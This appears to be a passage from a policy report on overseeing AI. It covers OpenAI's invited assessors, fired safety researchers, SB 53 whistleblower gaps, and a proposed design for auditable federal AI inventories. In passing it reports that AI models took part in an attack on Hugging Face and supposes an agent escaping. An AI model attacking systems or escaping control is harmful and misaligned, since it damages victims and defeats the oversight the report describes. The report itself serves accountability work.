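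In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave or what happens inside them. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Because developers release new models every few months, a delayed report may describe a model that few people still use.

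These assessors work at the company's invitation, unlike GAO or an inspector general. A company that dislikes an assessor's findings can decline to renew the agreement or agree only to a narrower scope next time. Assessors may also depend on the company's resources. METR also investigated the Hugging Face attack, and *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that its inquiry used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided for free. The inquiry ran on a model from the same family as the ones that took part in the attack.

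The credits paid for computing and don't necessarily indicate bias, since an outsider has few other ways to get that much access to a company's models. The choice of model is a subtler problem. If models from one family tend to overlook the same things, using one to study the others could leave gaps that nobody notices. A second team could check for this by repeating part of the analysis with another company's model.

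### Staff who talk to assessors

An assessor needs staff to tell it where to look, and a dispute at OpenAI in October raised doubts about whether staff can do so safely. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

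All three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

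Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. Both accounts could be partly right if the researchers shared something that a reasonable policy would protect while doing work the company had asked them to do. Either way, employees who aren't sure what they may tell an assessor will probably say less, and OpenAI has since invited in four assessors. A written list of what staff may share, which the assessors could publish, would remove much of that uncertainty.

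SB 53's whistleblower protections would give limited help in a case like this. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Safety researchers would probably qualify, but a server engineer who notices an agent escaping might not.

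The law also protects reports only if they go to the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. METR is not on this list, so even an employee who clearly qualifies could lose the law's protection by giving the same information to the company's own assessor instead of the attorney general. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it mainly protects people who report lawbreaking to the government or to their employer.

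The report must also concern either a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk is as narrow here as for incidents, so an employee would have to decide whether a problem like the Hugging Face attack was serious enough before knowing whether the law would protect them.

### Who should verify the documents

Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in 2025 that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Events in 2026 largely support this. The February complaint came from a watchdog, and the July attack came to light because its victim noticed it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement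 to address opponents' concerns.

In *Trust but Verify*, the November report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer and colleagues are more optimistic about the law's basic approach, which gives the report its title. Companies know the most about their own technology, so the law lets them design their safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. The report treats SB 53 as a first step and identifies three things California needs to do next:

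- Build up the organizations that can evaluate models and assess companies.
- Make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and work out which reports need attention first.
- Prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and designs its own successors.

The Hugging Face case supports the second recommendation most directly, since the state's definition excluded the most prominent incident of the year. The first is harder to carry out because few people have the necessary skills, and they move between the companies, the assessors and the government. Among the report's own contributors, one writer works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors. Another has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, a third has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves give regulators people who understand the companies, but they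 make independence harder to guarantee.

California has started to build the pool of verifiers. Under SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September, a state agency must certify independent verification organizations by January 2028. In an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, an Assembly committee described these organizations as a kind of super-auditor, able to judge whether a developer goes beyond the legal minimum. The companion law creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

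Certified verifiers achieve little if developers don't have to use them. Newsom's September order asked for proposals to place a verifier inside each frontier company to check the company's safety framework, reports and risk assessments. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the resulting recommendations, which go further. The state would set minimum standards for AI companies instead of letting them write their own. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order a model shut down immediately in an emergency.

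Much of this would need new legislation, and proposals that haven't passed put little pressure on anyone. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes one such proposal, for independent audits by state-licensed auditors. Illinois already has an audit requirement, but it doesn't take effect until 2028.

### Who can act on the disclosures

Frontier developers and federal agencies answer to different readers, who have different powers:

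| | Frontier developers | Federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand internal records? | State attorneys general, by subpoena | GAO, inspectors general and congressional committees |
| Who checks from inside? | Assessors the company has invited | Inspectors general, under powers set by law |
| Who can impose consequences? | Courts, if an attorney general sues | Congress, through budgets and hearings; OMB |
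| Who can lose trust and leave? | Customers and investors | Almost nobody |

Federal agencies are checked more reliably than frontier developers. GAO examined the Small Business Administration's missing inventory without needing the agency's invitation, and it published its findings. But GAO can only recommend changes, and agencies sometimes decline to make them. An attorney general has to build a case against a developer, which can resist, but a court can then order the developer to change its practices.

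Customers and investors could put more pressure on frontier developers than the public can on an agency, if they had comparable figures. OpenAI has disclosed 27 incidents and Anthropic four, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's tests are safer, because each company decides what to count and publish. A business choosing between them would learn more if both had to count incidents under the same definition and an assessor confirmed that nothing was missing.

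Hugging Face could see the intrusion in its own systems, investigate it and publish its findings, and it had the standing to be heard when it complained. But a borrower whose loan an agency's model wrongly flags as fraudulent may never learn that a model was involved.

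## Designing an inventory that can be checked and used

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a good written rule for its AI inventory. Its March 2025 policy told staff to list each AI use as soon as it began and to update the entry whenever something important changed. A year later, GAO reported faults in 62 entries of an inventory with 126 active uses, and found that some tools were missing. The IRS had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 because it had lost staff. Anyone drafting an inventory rule therefore has to decide what the entries should contain and who will check them.

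### What counts as one entry

The IRS built a tool to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units now use it to find returns that may break the rules. The agency covered all three uses in one inventory entry because they had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries, since each use could have its own risks, start date and label.

GAO's approach is better for anyone who wants to question the agency. A rule could define an entry as one AI system in one program and give entries that use the same software a shared system number. The list would get longer, but readers could count either systems or uses. GAO also wanted the IRS to split an entry covering two programming aids, but that split would help the public much less because both aids serve the same internal staff.

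The definition of AI should be broad, so that an agency can't leave out a scoring model by calling it simple, and it should stay the same from year to year. IRS officials told GAO that federal rules covered every regression model, a standard statistical method for making predictions, in 2023 but not in 2024, so entries could come and go without any change in the software. A broad definition brings in many trivial entries, but a drafter can limit the burden by asking only a few questions about most of them.

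Inventories need a compromise for office products. Agencies could keep reporting routine uses on one form but write a separate entry when staff use a chatbot on a particular person's case. They would then have to find out how their staff use chatbots, which many agencies may not know.

### Permanent IDs and a log of changes

In its 2025 instructions, OMB forbids agencies to reuse an ID but lets them delete the ID column from their public files. Agencies can also drop a retired system after listing it as retired once. Outsiders then lose track of the system. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* notes that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service, was in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 one. The FBI might have stopped using it or decided it was too sensitive to list.

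Publishing permanent IDs would cost very little. Das and colleagues also recommend a public log that records changes to the questions as well as the answers and keeps retired entries visible. OMB already posts the combined files on GitHub, which stores earlier versions of files. If OMB added agencies' updates there as they arrived, it would have most of the log without buying anything. Agencies would still have to record when they merge, split or rename entries.

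### Reasons for new labels, and codes for missing answers

An agency that lowers a system's label to "not high-impact" can usually skip the governance questions without explaining the change. Das and colleagues would require an explanation for every move into or out of the top category. The explanation would state the old and new labels, the office responsible, the evidence, and whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed.

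Explaining label changes would be a small burden. Of the 1,332 uses matched between 2024 and 2025, 187 did not keep an equivalent label in a year when OMB had replaced the categories, and agencies left 86 of those without any label. Even explaining all 187 would take fewer than 200 short paragraphs across the government, plus some for systems that nobody could match.

Agencies might still paste in a standard sentence, as the Justice Department did 32 times. The rule should therefore require at least one claim that could be checked and found false, such as how often staff reject the AI's output. For uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, an official who wants to assign a lower label must already send the chief AI officer a written justification, which OMB sees only on request. Agencies could automatically send it to an outside reviewer with almost no extra work.

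Each empty field should also have a code showing whether the agency owes the answer, the answer is pending, the agency has lawfully withheld it, or the question doesn't apply. These codes would have shown readers how many of VA's blanks were overdue. A "pending" code should come with a due date, or agencies could use it forever. An agency might choose the wrong code, but a checker can prove that much more easily than work out what a blank means.

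### Someone to check the entries

An inspector general, rather than the chief AI officer, should check the inventory, because an inspector general is more independent and can demand records. Under M-25-21, the chief AI officer promotes AI adoption, maintains the inventory, oversees compliance and can waive the safeguards.

Each year, the checker should draw a random sample of inventory entries to compare with contracts, test reports and system logs, and a random sample of contracts to see whether any involve AI that the agency hasn't listed. If one entry in ten is seriously wrong, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the faulty entries. That is enough to reveal a widespread problem, but measuring the error rate precisely would take a larger sample.

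Contract records can also fail to show that an agency is using AI. The Small Business Administration's deal with Palantir appears in contracting records as "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", according to Bracken. A search of contract titles for "AI" would miss it, but a search for companies known to sell AI would find it. IRS procurement officials told GAO that contracts often describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology. The IRS officials responsible for ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities, said they hadn't known that its service used AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that vendors sometimes introduce AI to agencies that haven't asked for it.

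A drafter should restore the contract number that OMB removed from the inventory form in 2025 and require vendors to disclose AI in what they sell. The IRS has contract software that uses AI to search the full text of documents, and lists it in its own inventory. But as of May 2025, its procurement officials had no plans to search existing contracts for AI.

### Updates and notices

OMB encourages agencies to update their public lists during the year but generally doesn't require it. The IRS began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats in November 2022, and the tool reached even the internal inventory only in June 2025. A rule could give agencies 30 days to update an entry after any of these events:

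- The system starts or stops affecting real cases.
- Another program begins using it.
- Its label changes.
- The agency replaces the underlying model or the vendor.

Minor software updates should not count, because vendors release them so often that staff would soon stop keeping up.

An up-to-date entry is still little use to someone who doesn't know that an AI system handled their case. Langevin (2026) explains in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the 2024 rules required public notice in plain language, but the 2025 rules only encourage agencies to consult the public. She worries about WISeR, a planned Medicare test that would use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. A patient whose treatment Medicare refuses needs to know that AI was involved while there is still time to appeal.

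The cheapest way to notify people is to add a line to a letter the agency already sends, giving the inventory ID and a way to object. This wouldn't work for a tool that selects people for investigation, since a notice could warn them, but the agency could tell them once it takes formal action. There is little direct evidence on how people respond to notices about government AI, so an agency should first try them in one program and count the objections.

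### A consequence for failure

OMB tells agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, but attaches no penalty. Federal information systems need security approval to operate, so one option is for officials to refuse to renew it for any system without a current inventory entry.

OMB currently keeps security approval separate from the review of AI risks, and joining them could cause problems. An approval may cover a much larger system, so withdrawing it could shut down functions that have nothing to do with AI. Experts also told GAO that the approval process is already a barrier to adopting new technology.

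Contract money is an easier place to start. A contracting officer could refuse to sign or extend a contract for AI without an inventory ID. The check takes a minute and comes when the agency wants the contract. Das and colleagues found that contractors were involved in about 63% of the 2025 entries that had to report who built the system. Systems without contractors would need a different penalty, such as a freeze on expanding them to new offices.

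No one has tried this with AI inventories. The best precedent is OMB's 2010 decision to halt funding for a National Archives project after a review.

A penalty that punishes incomplete entries more than missing ones would make the lists worse, because staff would leave systems out. IRS officials told GAO that they would rather receive a partial entry than none, and a rule should follow the same principle. It could give an office 90 days to complete an entry it has volunteered, and reserve the funding block for systems that a checker has to find.

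### The case for a shorter form

OMB had good reasons to shorten the form in 2025. It considered listing every use of commercial software impracticable as AI spreads through ordinary products, and M-25-21 calls for the fewest requirements necessary for trustworthy use. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* describes the change as a way for agencies to focus on mission-specific and high-impact uses.

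Staffing is also a serious constraint. One IRS research group lost 63 people who had worked on AI, and Langevin expects small agencies to struggle even to set up basic procedures. A longer form doesn't guarantee more information. The American register covers more subjects than any other country's but has the lowest completion rate.

FAS, a science policy organization, valued the fuller 2024 inventory because it tracked risks and let vendors see what agencies needed. But four of the inventory's questions were less useful. They covered access to computing resources, such as how long a team had waited for developer tools, and Justice left all four blank for the 189 entries that had to answer them. OMB was right to drop these questions because it could collect that information in an internal survey.

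OMB also asked agencies whether documentation of a system's performance and intended use was available. Agencies reported complete documentation for only 17.2% of the 2024 entries and none for 16.3%. OMB should bring this question back, because an auditor could use the answers to decide where to look first and each answer takes an agency one click.

Das and Guha suggest a few core fields for every entry, such as an ID, the responsible organization, the stage and the date of the last update. Extra sets of questions would cover subjects such as risk and appeals. But if an agency's own label for a system determines whether the agency must answer them, each extra question gives it more reason to choose a lower label.

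A drafter can reduce that temptation by tying the extra questions to what a system does. An agency would have to describe the testing, errors, human review and appeals for any system that scores, ranks, matches or flags identifiable people, even if the agency doesn't consider the output a "principal basis" for decisions. Agencies already have to answer such questions for 227 deployed high-impact entries, and this rule would probably add several hundred more, so the list of extra questions should be short. An agency could still misdescribe a system, but it is easier to check whether a system ranks people than whether its ranking is the principal basis for a decision.

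### What to report privately

Some information is too sensitive to publish. In December 2024, the IRS listed 107 uses in its internal inventory and 49 in its public one. By June 2025, it had marked 65 of its 126 active uses as sensitive or as research that it didn't have to report. Its Criminal Investigation unit had also left out several tools that gather online information to build criminal cases. Officials there said listing them might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement.

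GAO's answer was to put a general description in the main internal inventory and the details in a separate, restricted one. The same split could work between a public inventory and one for an overseer. Details that would help someone evade a tool, such as its detection thresholds, should go only to the overseer. So should unfixed security flaws, test files with personal records, and early incident reports, which staff may write more frankly if they know they won't be public.

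The public version should still give the purpose, the reason for the label, overall error rates and the number of appeals, unless a specific law forbids it. Publishing that a face-matching tool is wrong in 2% of searches doesn't help a suspect hide from it.

Private reporting fails if the overseer never reads the reports, and outsiders wouldn't know. The rule should make the overseer publish, for each agency, how many uses the agency withheld, how many of those the overseer examined, and how many had problems. An inspector general or a congressional committee would be a better overseer than OMB alone, because OMB is also pressing agencies to adopt AI faster.

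### A thin entry, rewritten

The version below fills in the blanks in VA's 2025 entry for its Care Assessment Needs Score and adds a few other facts. The list of data comes from VA's 2024 entry, which also listed race or ethnicity as an input. The other details are invented to show how specific an entry should be.

| Field | Rewritten entry | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affected | Nurses use the score every Monday to choose which patients to call first | Call records at a few clinics |
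| Data | Demographics, medical conditions, lab results, medications, use of health care, social circumstances and history, vital signs | The model's actual list of inputs |
| Race or ethnicity | Used. In March 2026, VA tested a version without it and kept it because the score became less accurate for two groups | The March test report, and the results for each group |
| Personal information | Yes. The 2024 answer ("no") was wrong, and VA corrected it on May 4, 2026 | The privacy assessment and the log of changes |
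| Errors | In a test on 40,000 past patients, the score missed 28% of those who entered the hospital within 90 days | The test file, from which the auditor can recalculate the figure |
| Human review | A nurse reads the chart before calling. From January to March, nurses decided not to call 18% of flagged patients | Logs of when nurses opened the charts |
| Label | High-impact, because a low score can delay a call to a patient who needs one | The signed impact assessment |

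Suppose the auditor picks 50 calls at random and the logs show that nurses opened the chart first in only 20 of them. The entry's account of human review is then wrong, and the auditor can report that without being an expert on the model. If VA had written only that the score "always requires human in the loop", as it did for its radiology tool, the auditor would have much less to test.

Someone who knows the system could write this entry quickly if VA has done the testing. If it hasn't, the entry should include the date by which the testing will be done.

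An accurate entry doesn't settle whether the system is good enough. A score that misses 28% of the patients who end up in the hospital may miss too many, or it may do better than nurses do without it. With a specific number, clinicians and veterans' groups could at least argue about that.

### Checklist for a drafter

- Does each entry cover one system in one program, with a shared number for common software?
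- Do IDs stay the same, and do old answers and retired systems stay visible?
- Must an agency give a specific reason whenever a label changes?
- Can readers tell an overdue answer from one that is pending, withheld or not required?
- Does an independent official sample both entries and contracts every year and publish the results?
- Which events require an update, and how soon?
- Will people affected by a decision receive the system's ID and a way to object?
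- Does an unlisted system lose money or permission to expand, and is the penalty lighter for an incomplete entry?
- Does an overseer receive what the agency withholds, and publish how much of it there is?
- Is the duty in a statute with no end date?
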